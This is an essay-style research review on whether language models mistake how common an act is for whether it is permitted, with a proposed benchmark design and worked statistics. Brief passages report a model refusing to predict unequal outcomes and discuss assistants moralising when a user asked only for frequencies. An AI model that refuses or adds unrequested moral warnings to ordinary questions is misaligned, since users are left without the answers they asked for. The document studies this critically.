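### When the majority's view counts as correct

Researchers who do not want to choose a moral principle often ask people what they think and count the majority's answer as correct. Rai and colleagues did this for how onlookers should react. At least three people rated each incident, so two people could decide the correct answer. The incidents come from Social-Chem-101, a collection of everyday situations for which people wrote rules of thumb, such as that a certain act is rude. In 2021, other researchers trained a model called Delphi on many such judgments to label acts as acceptable or not. Training a chat assistant usually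 includes a similar step, in which developers reward replies that human raters prefer.

Asking people what they approve of is the obvious way to learn etiquette, because their approval largely determines what is appropriate. On moral questions, widespread agreement is some evidence of what is right, and a developer who relies on it does not have to impose a personal view.

If a benchmark counts an act as permissible because most raters approved of it, its labels record how common approval is. A model could then get a perfect score by estimating the share of people who approve, even if it had no other idea of what makes an act permissible. The benchmark would measure the model's knowledge of an injunctive norm (what people approve of), but could not show whether the model confuses approval with rightness.

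The confusion is easiest to see where a law determines what is permitted. Many drivers in the American focus groups described earlier considered 10 mph over the limit acceptable. If developers asked such drivers whether driving at that speed was "okay" and used their answers to teach a model what is permitted, the model would learn to say yes, which is wrong under traffic law. The developers could avoid this by asking raters whether it is legal or, better, by checking the law.

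A majority vote also hides disagreement, because an act that 51% of raters approve of gets the same label as one that everybody approves of. A model trained on such labels may learn to state one side of a divided opinion as though it were a rule. The same would happen if the raters all came from one country and the user lived in another.

The hiring benchmark relies on a principle instead of counting votes, so anyone who rejects the principle can reject the score. The two methods test different things, and neither settles what is right. A high score on a benchmark based on votes mainly shows that a model can predict the raters' votes.

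### The first number that comes to mind

Values could also influence a model's estimates of what is common. GPT-5.5's refusal to predict unequal outcomes is one possible case. Another is that the models in the study of onlookers predicted punishment more often than people did, perhaps because their predictions reflected a view that offenders deserved it. But people also write more about confrontations than about onlookers who walk away, so the models may have learned an exaggerated frequency from their training text. The study also compared the models with people's expectations, not with the behavior of real onlookers, and Rai and colleagues point out that people may themselves expect more punishment than there is.

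Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, tested the influence of values more directly by adapting experiments on people. In those experiments, people's judgments of what is normal, or the first number they thought of, often shifted from the average towards the ideal. The researchers asked GPT-4, in separate conversations, for the average, the ideal, and the first number that "comes to mind" for 40 quantities, such as how many hours of television people watch in a day. GPT-4 gave usable answers for 36 quantities. For 24 of these, the first number was on the ideal side of the average, compared with 18 expected by chance (p = 0.033).

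The numbers themselves are strange, as these examples show:

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | First number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television in a day | 3.36 | 1.85 | 3.25 |
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 |
| Times checking a phone in a day | 79.35 | 22.24 | 3.6 |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| Parking tickets in a year | 2.05 | 0 | 5.5 |

An intake of 3.7 calories a day is neither normal nor ideal. The answer counts as a pull towards the ideal only because 3.7, like 2,000, is below 2,400. When people answered a similar question, the first numbers they gave averaged 1,859 calories.

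GPT-4 seems to have given a number near 3 whatever the question was. At the lowest randomness setting, its first number was exactly 3 for 30 of the 40 quantities and between 2 and 4 for the rest. Answering this way is enough to produce the result. The ideal was lower than the average for 30 of the 36 quantities, many of them bad things such as lies and school bullying, so a small number usually falls on the ideal side of the average. If a program always answered "3", its answer would fall on the ideal side for 26 of the 36, two more than GPT-4's. The comparison with chance is therefore misleading, and the experiment does not show that values influenced the numbers.

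The wording is another problem. The question about the average asked how many hours a person "watches", but the other two asked about hours "for a person to watch", which can express a recommendation, as in "the film for you to watch". So even if the first numbers had been sensible, GPT-4 might have been misreading the question as partly about what people should do, rather than estimating wrongly.

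### An invented hobby

A second experiment in the same paper avoids both problems. The researchers invented a hobby called "glubbing", so GPT-4 could not already know how much people do it or whether it is good for them. Each prompt listed the weekly hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve centred on 45. One version said glubbing was healthy and gave better grades to people who did more of it. Another warned of serious health risks and gave better grades to people who did less. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the first number of glubbing hours that came to mind, and repeated each version 100 times.

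The first numbers averaged 46.7 when glubbing was healthy and 36.5 when it was harmful. The hours in the two published prompts average about 44 and 42, so the numbers were about 3 hours above the average in the healthy case and 6 hours below it in the harmful case. Randomly assigned grades produced no significant shift, so GPT-4 had responded to what the grades implied about glubbing and not just to their presence. The result was similar when the hours clustered around two values, 35 and 65, instead of one.

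This is much better evidence that values can influence a model's answers, because the researchers changed the value of glubbing while keeping the hours roughly the same. But when they asked GPT-4 for the average, its answers did not differ significantly from the hours in the list, whether glubbing was good, bad or neutral. The value of glubbing affected the answers only when the researchers asked for whatever number came to mind, which is not a question about frequency.

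An assistant like this could give a correct average when asked and still produce misleading examples. If it were asked to describe an ordinary glubber, it might invent someone who follows the doctor's advice. A reader who took that description as typical would get a wrong idea of how people behave, even though the assistant had never made a false statement about frequency.

In a third experiment, GPT-4 read descriptions of teachers, dogs, hospitals and other things, and rated how average, how ideal and how prototypical each one was. For 39 of 46 descriptions, the rating for "prototypical" was on the ideal side of the rating for "average". However, one of the three questions in the prototypicality score asked whether the description was a "good example", which can easily be understood as praise. The ratings for the three questions were very similar, so this wording may not explain the whole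 result.

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues published a revised version of the research in 2025 as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*. According to *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), a summary from the German research centre CISPA, the pull towards an ideal appears consistently in areas such as public health and economic trends. An earlier workshop paper by Sivaprasad, *LLM Sample*, reports an effect on patient recovery times. That could matter to a patient who asks how long recovery usually takes and is told something closer to the ideal time.

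The cause of the bias is still unknown. On the project's page, Sivaprasad (2025) asks whether the ideals come from the original training text or from later training on human ratings. Both are plausible, since people often write about what they ought to eat or how much they should exercise, and raters may prefer replies that describe sensible behaviour. Prompting models to correct for the bias reduced it but did not remove it.

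### Grammar and price

Moral judgments can also affect a model's answers to questions unrelated to morality. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) asked models to rate the grammar of sentences about good and bad deeds on a scale from −10 to 10. Qwen2.5 7B gave 9.29 to a sentence about someone who used retirement savings to fund clean water projects. It gave −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", which is equally grammatical. Human ratings of grammar and morality were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05), but the two were clearly related in most of the open models (0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B). The closed models did not show this effect.

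The researchers also added an object to each sentence, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on a nurse's wrist, and asked about economic value. Some closed models again gave lower ratings when the sentence described a wrongful act. This result is harder to interpret because the models rated whole sentences, and in a sentence about donating a kidney, something other than the watch might count as valuable. The grammar result is easier to interpret, since describing a parent who abandons their children does not make a sentence ungrammatical.

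To test the cause, Cho and colleagues found a direction in the models' activations that separated good deeds from bad ones, and reversed it while the models were answering. The ratings of grammar and price then became more accurate, so moral content had been interfering with them. Bad grammar and low prices had little effect on moral ratings. The same interference from moral content could make a model underestimate how many parents abandon their children, but the experiment did not test ratings of how common an act is.

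## How can one test whether a model has understood a modal question?

Most things that people commonly do are permitted, and most forbidden acts are fairly rare. A model could therefore answer many questions about permission correctly by judging only how common each act is. To detect this, researchers need acts that break the pattern, such as speeding, which is common but forbidden. They also need questions that differ only in what they ask about the act, such as whether it is common or whether it is permitted. Nobody seems to have published such a test, though earlier studies supply most of what it would need. Başar and colleagues point out that there is no standard benchmark even for telling the senses of a modal verb apart.

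### Choosing the acts

The test needs four kinds of act, all of them possible, under a law or code that the prompt names. British motorways supply an example of each:

| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Common | driving a car at 65 mph | driving a car at over 70 mph |
| Rare | driving a hearse | riding a horse |

Researchers should take frequencies from counts where they can, because their own impressions are unreliable. For *Shades of Zero* (2025), Hu, Sosa and Ullman wrote 70 sets of event descriptions and asked 149 people to sort them. People agreed with the researchers' label 96% of the time for probable events but only 55% of the time for events labelled improbable, such as baking a cake in an air fryer. They often called those events probable.

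Real acts also differ in more than frequency. Riding a horse on a motorway is far more dangerous than driving at 75 mph, and common offences tend to be minor. If a model called speeding "allowed" more often than riding a horse, it might be responding to danger rather than frequency.

An invented setting avoids this problem, as the invented hobby of glubbing did in the research on values. Suppose a swimming pool has a rule about wearing a T-shirt in the water. The prompt says that the rule either allows or forbids it, and that either 70% or 1% of swimmers wear one. The act is the same in all four versions of the prompt, so its danger cannot explain a difference between the answers. However, including a percentage suggests that it matters, so real acts are still needed to find out whether frequency has any influence when the prompt doesn't mention it.

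A separate set of pairs tests whether a model mistakes rare events for impossible ones. For example, a few people can swim 50 metres under water on one breath, but nobody can swim 50 metres in five seconds. The wording in each pair should be similar, because Michaelov and colleagues found that related words can lead a model to give an impossible event a higher probability. The possible event should also be very unlikely. When 50 people rated how likely the events in *Shades of Zero* were, from 0 to 100, the improbable ones averaged 46 and the impossible ones 5. A model could tell those two groups apart by likelihood alone, without understanding what is possible.

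### Four questions about each act

Researchers then ask about each act in four wordings, in separate conversations so that one answer cannot influence the next. For driving a car at over 70 mph on a British motorway, the right answers are:

| Wording | Right answer |
|---|---|
| "How often do people ...?" | about 44% of cars in free-flowing traffic |
| "Is it possible to ...?" | yes |
| "Is it allowed to ...?" | no |
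| "Can one ...?" | depends on the sense |

Nobody can mark the answer to the last question without some context. "No" is right if the user is revising for a driving test, but if the user has just described an old van and wonders how fast it goes, the answer depends on the van. Researchers should write versions with each kind of context and one with none.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers the "allowed" question for many acts, and says yes at these invented rates:

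| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| Rare | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The effect of frequency is the difference between common and rare acts, averaged over permitted and forbidden ones. The effect of permission is the difference between permitted and forbidden acts, averaged over common and rare ones.

frequency effect = [(0.98 − 0.80) + (0.35 − 0.05)] / 2 = 0.24

permission effect = [(0.98 − 0.35) + (0.80 − 0.05)] / 2 = 0.69

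A model that understood the question perfectly would score 0 for frequency and 1 for permission, while a model that went only by frequency would score 1 for frequency and 0 for permission. This model mostly follows the rules, but its answers also depend considerably on how common an act is.

Accuracy alone would not show that frequency affects the model's answers. The model is right 84.5% of the time. Another model could answer yes to 84.5% of permitted acts and 15.5% of forbidden ones, whether common or rare. It would have the same accuracy and permission effect, but a frequency effect of zero. With equal numbers of acts for each combination of permission and frequency, the permission effect is always twice the accuracy minus one, so only the frequency effect adds information beyond accuracy.

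Whether frequency affects the model's answers more for forbidden acts or for permitted ones depends on the scale, so researchers should not conclude from the table that the model is more inclined to accept common forbidden acts than to reject rare permitted ones. Frequency raises the rate of "yes" by 30 percentage points for forbidden acts and only 18 for permitted ones, but the rate for common permitted acts is already 98% and can hardly go higher. On the odds scale, the effect is larger for permitted acts, where being common multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 12, compared with about 10 for forbidden acts.

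The precision of the result also depends on how many acts they use. With 50 different acts in each cell and one answer per act, the 95% margin of error on the frequency effect is about 0.09, so an effect of 0.24 is clearly above zero. With ten acts in each cell, the margin is about 0.21, and the true effect could be close to zero. Asking about the same ten acts many times would not help much, since the model may consistently give odd answers about one of them. Bhargava and colleagues dealt with this by reducing repeated answers to one verdict per scenario.

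In the swimming pool test, each act appears both as common and as rare, so researchers can compare its two answers directly. McNemar's test, which Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, used for paired results, counts only the pairs in which the answers differ. If b acts get "yes" only when common and c acts get "yes" only when rare, the statistic is

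χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

With b = 24 and c = 4, it is 361/28, or about 12.9. Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level.

### Which mistake did the model make?

A wrong "no" to the parental-leave question could come from any of the four mistakes described earlier, or from ignorance of the law. The four wordings help distinguish these causes, because each mistake should produce wrong answers to a different set of wordings.

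| Cause | Where the errors appear |
|---|---|
| Taking *can* in the wrong sense | "Can one" follows frequency, but "allowed" follows the rule |
| Inferring impossibility from rarity | "Possible" gets "no" for rare events |
| Inferring permission from frequency | "Allowed" follows frequency, even when the prompt quotes the rule |
| Letting values alter estimates | "How often" is further off for forbidden acts than for permitted acts that are equally common |
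| Not knowing the rule | "Allowed" is wrong until the prompt quotes the rule |

Ignorance of the rule is the hardest cause of error to recognise, because a model that doesn't know a rule may sensibly guess it from what people do, which also produces a frequency effect. Researchers should therefore ask about each real act twice, with and without the text of the rule. If quoting the rule removes the frequency effect, the model was probably guessing because it didn't know the rule. If the effect remains, the model is giving weight to frequency even when it has been given the rule.

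The answers to "can one" need more care, since there are three ways to read the question:

| Reading of *can* | Common, permitted | Rare, permitted | Common, forbidden | Rare, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules allow | yes | yes | no | no |
| What is possible | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| What is common | yes | no | yes | no |

A model may read "can one" differently on different occasions. Suppose it says "yes" to 100% of common permitted acts, 85% of rare permitted acts, 30% of common forbidden acts and 15% of rare forbidden acts. Only the possibility reading gives "yes" for a rare forbidden act, so the model used that reading 15% of the time. Only the base-rate reading gives "no" for a rare permitted act, so it used that reading another 15% of the time and took the question to be about the rules the remaining 70%. The results for common forbidden acts match this estimate,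 since both the possibility and base-rate readings give "yes" for them, which predicts the observed 30%. This calculation assumes that the model answers correctly once it has chosen a reading. If its answers to questions with "allowed" also follow frequency, that assumption is false, and nobody can tell from "can one" questions alone whether the model misread the verb or misjudged the rule.

### Controls

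Testers should ask each question in several wordings, including a reversed one. "Is it forbidden to wear a T-shirt?" should get the opposite answer to "Is it allowed to wear a T-shirt?", and comparing the two answers shows whether a model tends to say yes to everything. Testers should also vary the wording of the rule. Park and colleagues found that models responded strongly to the presence of *must*, so a model might match "must not" in the rule to "no" in the answer without considering what the rule covers. To check for this, testers can state the same prohibition without a modal verb, as in "T-shirts are for the changing room only."

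Removing words shows what the model relies on. If it answers "Can one wear a T-shirt under the pool's rules?" correctly but answers "Can one wear a T-shirt?" according to frequency, it needs the extra phrase to recognize that the question is about permission. Researchers should also remove the rule, which in the invented setting should reduce the permission effect to zero. Pasternak (2026) ran a similar check in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, where items asked which of two sentences fitted a context. Without the context, larger models still did slightly better than chance, so the sentences themselves contained clues to some of the answers.

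When a question offers two options, models may choose by position. Babarytskyi and colleagues showed 19 models, with up to 12 billion parameters, pairs of Ukrainian sentences labelled A and B and asked which one followed the standard language. They asked about each pair in both orders. Ten of the models chose the same sentence both times in fewer than 5% of pairs, whereas choosing at random would have given about 50%. These models nearly always picked the same letter in both orders.

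The researchers conclude that an accuracy score for such a model reflects its preference for a letter. This seems too strong for their own score, which averages over the two orders. Suppose a model's preference for A adds 5 units of log-probability to that option, and its preference for the correct sentence adds 1. The correct answer leads by 6 when it is A and trails by 4 when it is B, so the model chooses A both times. But the average lead is 1, because the preference for A cancels out. The base version of Gemma 3 12B was consistent on only 19% of pairs but scored 85% on the average, so it could probably identify many of the correct forms. However, if a person asked it only once, position would mostly determine the answer. Researchers should therefore report both consistency and the average score.

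The form of the answer matters too. When Bhargava and colleagues made models choose from a fixed list of outcomes, many answers that had strongly favoured the privileged person moved closer to equal treatment. A modal test should therefore collect free replies as well as yes-or-no answers. If a model classifies the replies, people should check a sample, preferably people who don't know what result the researchers hope for. Bhargava's team used a model as the judge, and a second model from another company agreed with it on 99.2% of 720 labels, but the only human checker was a co-author.

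Human raters also need to check the questions. Babarytskyi and colleagues had two native speakers, both of them authors, rate 368 pairs without seeing the answer key. The two agreed on 98.1%. Both rejected the key for four pairs, all contrasting the same two words for "probably", and the team dropped every pair of that kind. For a modal test, lawyers should check what the rules allow, while ordinary speakers should say what they take each "can one" question to mean. Ordinary speakers should also take the whole test, because people infer approval from frequency too. A model's frequency effect of 0.24 would mean something different if the human effect were 0.20 than if it were zero.

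### When the best reply is a question

If it is unclear whether "Can one take a year of leave?" is about law or money, a good reply covers both or asks which the user means, rather than just saying yes or no.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) reviews several benchmarks for ambiguous questions. Qulac (2019) and ClariQ (2020) concern the clarifying questions a search system might ask its user. AmbigQA (2020) lists the possible interpretations of a question, with a rewritten question and an answer for each, and CAmbigNQ (2023) adds clarifying questions. CLAMBER (2024) sorts ambiguous requests by type.

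In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether ten models could recognise ambiguous questions and whether they asked for clarification before answering them. They used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, is ambiguous because the answer differs for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80% of the time. When asked the questions themselves, they almost always answered without asking for clarification. Even the models that asked most often, from the Claude 3.5 family, did so in only about 5% of ambiguous cases. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models even less likely to ask.

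The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the models did worse on the unambiguous questions, so some of their apparent recognition came from calling too many questions ambiguous. The instructions also told the models to answer directly, which discourages them from asking for clarification. The researchers sorted replies into answers, refusals and clarifying questions, so a reply that gave the right actress for each film would count simply as an answer. The models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5, are also well behind current ones.

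Su and Cardie distinguish questions that are unclear about time, identity, version, scope, wording or place. An ambiguous *can* would come under wording, but their example of that category asks what the "flower of the dead" is in Spanish, and they report no separate results for modal verbs. A test of modal questions therefore needs its own items, and it should give a model credit for naming both readings as well as for asking which one is meant.

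A test should also penalise needless questions. The "regret" in the title of *One More Turn, Less Regret* is a measure of how much worse a choice is than the best one available. Suppose answering a clarifying question takes a user 1 unit of effort, and an answer to the wrong question wastes 10. Asking is then better than guessing if the chance of misreading the user is above 10%. But if a reply that covers both law and money takes only half a unit of extra reading, it is better than asking. Clarifying questions are more useful when a full answer to each reading would be long, as with a family's finances.

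### Three ways to measure the answer

Researchers can record the probability a model gives to a sentence, the answer it writes or the activations inside it. These often disagree.

| Measure | What researchers compare | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| String probability | "It is allowed" with "It is forbidden" | depends on what people usually write |
| Written answer | the reply with the rule | depends on how the model handles the question |
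| Activations | permitted acts with forbidden ones | the model may not use the information |

String probability is a tempting measure because it doesn't require the model to understand a question. But it depends on what people tend to say as well as on what is correct. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, express this for grammar as

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

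Here s is a string, m is the message the writer wants to express, and g records whether the writer expresses it grammatically. The sum runs over all messages and both values of g. Because the sum includes P(m), a grammatical sentence with an unusual message can be less probable than an ungrammatical one with a common message. For instance, GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than "The moon emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon. Researchers therefore compare sentences whose messages are nearly the same.

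Comparing the probabilities a model gives to "It is allowed" and "It is forbidden" is a poor test because the sentences have opposite messages, which people don't write equally often. People mostly put up signs to forbid things, and they seldom write that something ordinary is allowed. A better measure is how much the difference between the two log probabilities changes when the rule changes. Suppose "It is forbidden" leads by 1 bit when a pool's rule allows T-shirts and by 7 bits when it bans them. The model gives "forbidden" the higher probability both times, but changing the rule increases the difference by 6 bits. Researchers can measure the effect of the stated frequency in the same way.

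The Ukrainian study shows how far string probability can follow usage instead of a rule. Standard Ukrainian has a special form for addressing someone, so a man called Oleh becomes "Olezhe", but many speakers just say "Oleh". The 19 models gave the standard form the higher probability in only 15% of pairs on average, compared with 95% for subject-verb agreement. Babarytskyi and colleagues also found that models often gave higher probability to non-standard phrases that most Ukrainians use. They attribute this to the frequency of those phrases in text, though they give no counts. The low scores don't prove that a model can't identify the standard form. One Ukrainian assistant, Lapa, picked the standard sentence in 99% of all pairs when asked, but gave it the higher probability in 89%.

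Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested six models by measuring the probabilities they assigned to text and by asking them questions. In the simplest case, they measured how probable a model found each possible next word, or asked it which word was most likely to come next. Direct measurement generally did as well or better, and the two methods agreed less as the questions became more complicated. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about language does not prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge.

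With larger models, asking which of two sentences is better can work better than comparing their string probabilities. Pasternak tested 17 assistants on where the stress falls in a sentence. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. String probability beat chance for every model, and small models did much worse when asked. But when asked, Gemma 4 31B chose the better sentence up to 95% of the time, well above its score from string probability. Pasternak suggests that models rarely write words in capitals or bold unprompted, which makes the probabilities of such sentences less informative. In line with this, replacing the capitals with random symbols reduced accuracy more for string probability than for asking.

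Asking a model for a yes-or-no judgment on one sentence at a time worked worst, and with the random symbols the results were close to guessing. The modal test also relies on yes-or-no questions, so it may have the same weakness. Researchers should add questions that present two acts and ask which one the rules allow, with each pair shown in both orders. Pasternak compares string probability to production and answering to comprehension, so neither has to be the true measure of what a model knows.

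Activations may contain information that neither of the other measures reveals. Lepori and colleagues found this for impossible events, and *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports something similar for grammar. Classifiers applied to a model's activations predicted grammaticality better than string probability did, and their scores correlated only moderately with string probability. For the modal test, researchers could look for a direction in the activations that separates permitted acts from forbidden ones. They would have to use common and rare examples of both, because a direction found using only common permitted acts and rare forbidden ones might represent frequency instead.

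A model might represent the rule correctly and still write the wrong answer. It might also reach the right answer by reasoning in several steps, even if the probability it initially gave to "yes" favored the wrong one. Users receive the written answer, so that should be the main measure, taken with the model's usual settings. The model's internal representation of the rule and its initial probability of "yes" can help explain the written answer.

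### What would a positive result show?

Suppose a model shows a clear frequency effect in the swimming pool test, with the rule quoted and all the controls in place. Because the researchers changed only the stated percentage, they could conclude that it influenced the model's answers about what is allowed. They could conclude much less from real acts alone, because common offences also tend to be minor, and people argue about them more.

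Even the cleaner result would not establish the cause. The model might associate "most people do it" with "it's fine" because people often write the two together. It might have a single representation for what is normal and what is permitted. Or it might treat the percentage as a hint that the pool doesn't enforce its rule, and answer based on what swimmers can get away with. Asking separately whether the pool enforces the rule would help test the last explanation.

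To test whether the model relies on a shared representation, researchers could change its activations along a direction for frequency and see whether its answers about permission also change. If they do, that direction affects answers about both frequency and permission, though an imprecise intervention can disturb many things at once. Researchers can study the influence of training more easily by comparing versions of the same model. Babarytskyi and colleagues compared a 12-billion-parameter base model before and after further training on Ukrainian text. Its accuracy, measured by string probability, rose from 80% to 89%, mostly because it improved on the forms of address and non-standard phrases. Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it could similarly show when a frequency effect first appears. If only the assistant had the effect, the original training text could not be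 the whole cause, but the people who rated the assistant's replies might have had the same habit and passed it on.

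## Why does the confusion matter for questions about values?

Users may find it harder to notice that a model has told them what is common instead of what is permitted when they ask about values. A father who gets a wrong answer about parental leave can look up the law, but no law will settle whether it is all right for a mother to read her teenage son's messages. If she asks an assistant and it replies "Most parents do it", she can easily take that for an answer, even though it doesn't tell her whether she would be wronging him.

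### From common to permissible

"Most parents do it" answers the mother's question only if she supplies the rest of an argument:

1. Most people do it.
2. People accept what most people do.
3. Whatever people accept is permissible.
4. Therefore, it is permissible.

A model's claim about how common a behavior is may be wrong. American students have repeatedly overestimated how much their classmates drink, and a model that learned about student life from their posts could make the same mistake. People also do many things they don't consider acceptable. Nearly everyone interrupts others now and then, but few think it is fine to be interrupted. Deutchman and colleagues mention a gap in the other direction, in which people approve of sustainable shopping but believe few others do it.

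People can also accept something wrong. In a survey published in 1961, about 90% of doctors at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Patients who would have wanted to settle their affairs had good reason to object. By the late 1970s, nearly all the doctors in a similar survey preferred to tell patients the diagnosis. If acceptance made a practice permissible, the doctors of 1961 would have had nothing to correct, and their critics would have been mistaken until most doctors agreed with them.

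Part of the argument's appeal comes from the word "accept", which can mean "put up with" or "approve of". People do put up with most common behaviour, if only because objecting is tiring, but that surely doesn't make the behaviour permissible. The argument works only if "accept" has the same meaning throughout, and neither meaning makes it plausible both that common behaviour is accepted and that accepted behaviour is permissible.

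Even if all the premises were true, they would not support any conclusion about rare acts. Inferring that a father may not take a year of leave because few fathers do requires assuming that people accept *only* what most people do, which is plainly false.

The classic objection to such arguments comes from David Hume, who complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. The share of parents who read their children's messages, whether 51% or 99%, doesn't entail that they may do so. The argument above links fact to value with the claim that whatever people accept is permissible, so Hume's objection doesn't make it invalid. But that claim is itself a moral one, which no survey of behaviour can establish. Some relativists would defend it, since they hold that right and wrong depend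 on what a society approves of. They would still have to say which society the mother belongs to, and whether her son's friends are part of it.

### Where practice makes the rule

The best reply to Hume's objection is that some rules come partly from practice. English speakers once said "thou" to one person and "you" to several, and in the seventeenth century Quakers objected that "you" was bad grammar when addressed to one person. It is correct today because everybody says it. Etiquette is similar. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports ratings of 150 everyday behaviours in particular situations. People rated the behaviours they considered more common as more appropriate, with a correlation of 0.84. The researchers point out that each could influence the other, since people also avoid what others consider inappropriate.

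In a 1969 case about the North Sea continental shelf, the International Court of Justice held that a widespread practice among states becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires them to. States observe many ceremonies almost without exception, but only out of courtesy or tradition. The same distinction applies in an office, where most people eat lunch at around noon and most leave other people's lunches alone. These habits may be equally common, but only the second is a rule. People object if a colleague takes someone else's lunch, but not if a colleague eats at two.

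A base rate can provide most of a good answer to "Can I start a work email with 'Hi'?" if the assistant also knows whether people object to the alternatives. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell a group's rules from its habits. A small model joined a group of other models discussing exam questions. The group had an arbitrary rule, such as including a certain symbol in every message, and its members refused to share their reasoning with a newcomer who broke it. Nobody told the newcomer the rule, but a separate module tried to work it out from the members' messages and edited the newcomer's messages to fit.

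In one version, the members also had three habits that they did not enforce, such as using the invented word "velmish". The better a model was at following the rule, the more it also copied the habits, and it kept copying them when the researchers penalised this. Copying everything is a sensible precaution for a newcomer who doesn't know the rule, at least when copying has no downside. But one model also wrote a description of the rule that turned the group's habits into requirements, stating that every response *must* contain the symbol and all three habits.

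### Three questions and their answers

If a German father asks whether he can take a year of parental leave, a good answer is "Yes. German law gives you up to three years of unpaid leave if you meet the conditions and notify your employer in time. Whether you can afford a year depends on your savings and your partner's income." It would be wrong to answer "Not really, most fathers take a few months." The assistant should mention the average only if it is useful to him, as it might be if he wants to know how unusual his request will seem at work. It can then add that most fathers take much less, and that this does not affect his right to the leave.

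When someone asks about a common but harmful practice, saying that it is common is not enough. Suppose a parent asks "Can I smack my child?" UNICEF estimated in 2024 that about 330 million children under five regularly receive physical punishment at home, so "Yes, lots of parents do" is accurate, but it leaves out whether smacking is legal and how it affects the child. Wales has banned smacking since 2022, while every American state lets parents use some physical punishment. The effects on the child do not depend on whether it is legal. Many studies link smacking to more aggression and worse mental health, although part of the link may arise because parents smack difficult children more often.

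A good answer to a parent in Texas would be "The law allows it within limits, but I'd advise against it, because it tends to make behaviour worse over time", followed by some alternatives. For a parent in Wales, the answer should begin with "No". If either parent seems ashamed, the assistant could mention that many parents have done it, but not as a reason to continue.

Other questions have no single answer because the standard depends on who is asking. Someone who asks "Can I eat meat on Fridays?" probably has a religious rule in mind. Since 2011, the Catholic bishops of England and Wales have asked Catholics to abstain from meat on Fridays. In the United States, Catholics may choose another penance on most Fridays outside Lent. "Yes, most Catholics do" wouldn't help a woman in Leeds who wants to follow her church's rule, even if it were true. A better answer is "If you're a Catholic in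 England, your bishops ask you not to, unless you have a reason such as ill health. If you follow another tradition, which one is it?"

Professions have such rules too. A British nurse who asks whether she can accept £50 from a patient needs to know that her professional code requires nurses to refuse all but the most trivial gifts. A hairdresser could accept the same amount from a client. The assistant doesn't have to judge whether the rule is good in either case, because the user has asked what it requires. But if a group's rules allow something dangerous, an assistant that reports them should also mention the danger.

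### When the user only wants the odds

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and moralise when a user has asked only what is common. Suppose a mother asks how many 16-year-olds in her country have drunk alcohol. If the assistant replies, "Teenagers shouldn't drink, and you should talk to your son about the risks," she still doesn't know whether her son is unusual. A good answer gives the share from a recent survey and explains what it counted as drinking, since a sip of wine at a wedding differs from getting drunk every weekend. She can then ask for advice if she wants it.

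Models can answer questions about likelihood without moralising, as their predictions about witnesses showed in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*. Nobody seems to have measured how often assistants moralise when asked ordinary questions of this kind.

A moral remark is sometimes appropriate. Somebody who asks "What are the chances of being stopped if I drive home after four pints?" is asking for a probability but, unlike the mother, has also revealed a plan that could kill someone. An assistant that gave only the figure would answer the literal question but ignore the danger, which is more urgent.

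### How frequencies affect readers

Learning that a behaviour is common mainly changes what people believe others think of it. Deutchman and colleagues asked participants to rate behaviours such as cheating on a test or stealing a colleague's lunch, then told them that either 80% or 20% of the people in the story did it, and asked for new ratings. The table shows how far the ratings moved across five studies, in standard deviations, and covers only behaviours that people tend to see as bad.

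| What participants rated | Told that 80% do it | Told that 20% do it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether others approve | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral others think it is | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| How moral they themselves think it is | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| How likely they would be to do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

These participants readily inferred that common behaviour was accepted, but mostly did not infer that it was permissible. In their own moral judgments, they became a little more lenient about unfair or unconventional behaviour after hearing that it was common, but slightly stricter about harmful behaviour whichever figure they heard. Lindström's experiments, described earlier, found a more consistent effect on people's own judgments, possibly because Deutchman's participants already had firm opinions about cheating and stealing.

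A reader who hears "most people do it" may therefore still think the behaviour is wrong but expect nobody to mind, which could affect a decision such as whether to confess to something. The small drop in people's intentions to do something after hearing that it was rare is closer to the parental-leave case, but it is uncertain whether the same would happen with a perfectly respectable choice.

The number of people who do something seems to matter, as well as how often they do it. In *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, participants who read about an imaginary city thought a behaviour was more acceptable there if many different people did it. "Most people do it" is this kind of information, but it should have less effect on choices that people make without regard to others. According to *Norm nudging*, telling people what others do changes their behaviour little unless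 their choice depends on what they expect of others. Someone choosing a painkiller has less reason to care what most people do than someone deciding how much to tip.

### Should, or most people think one should?

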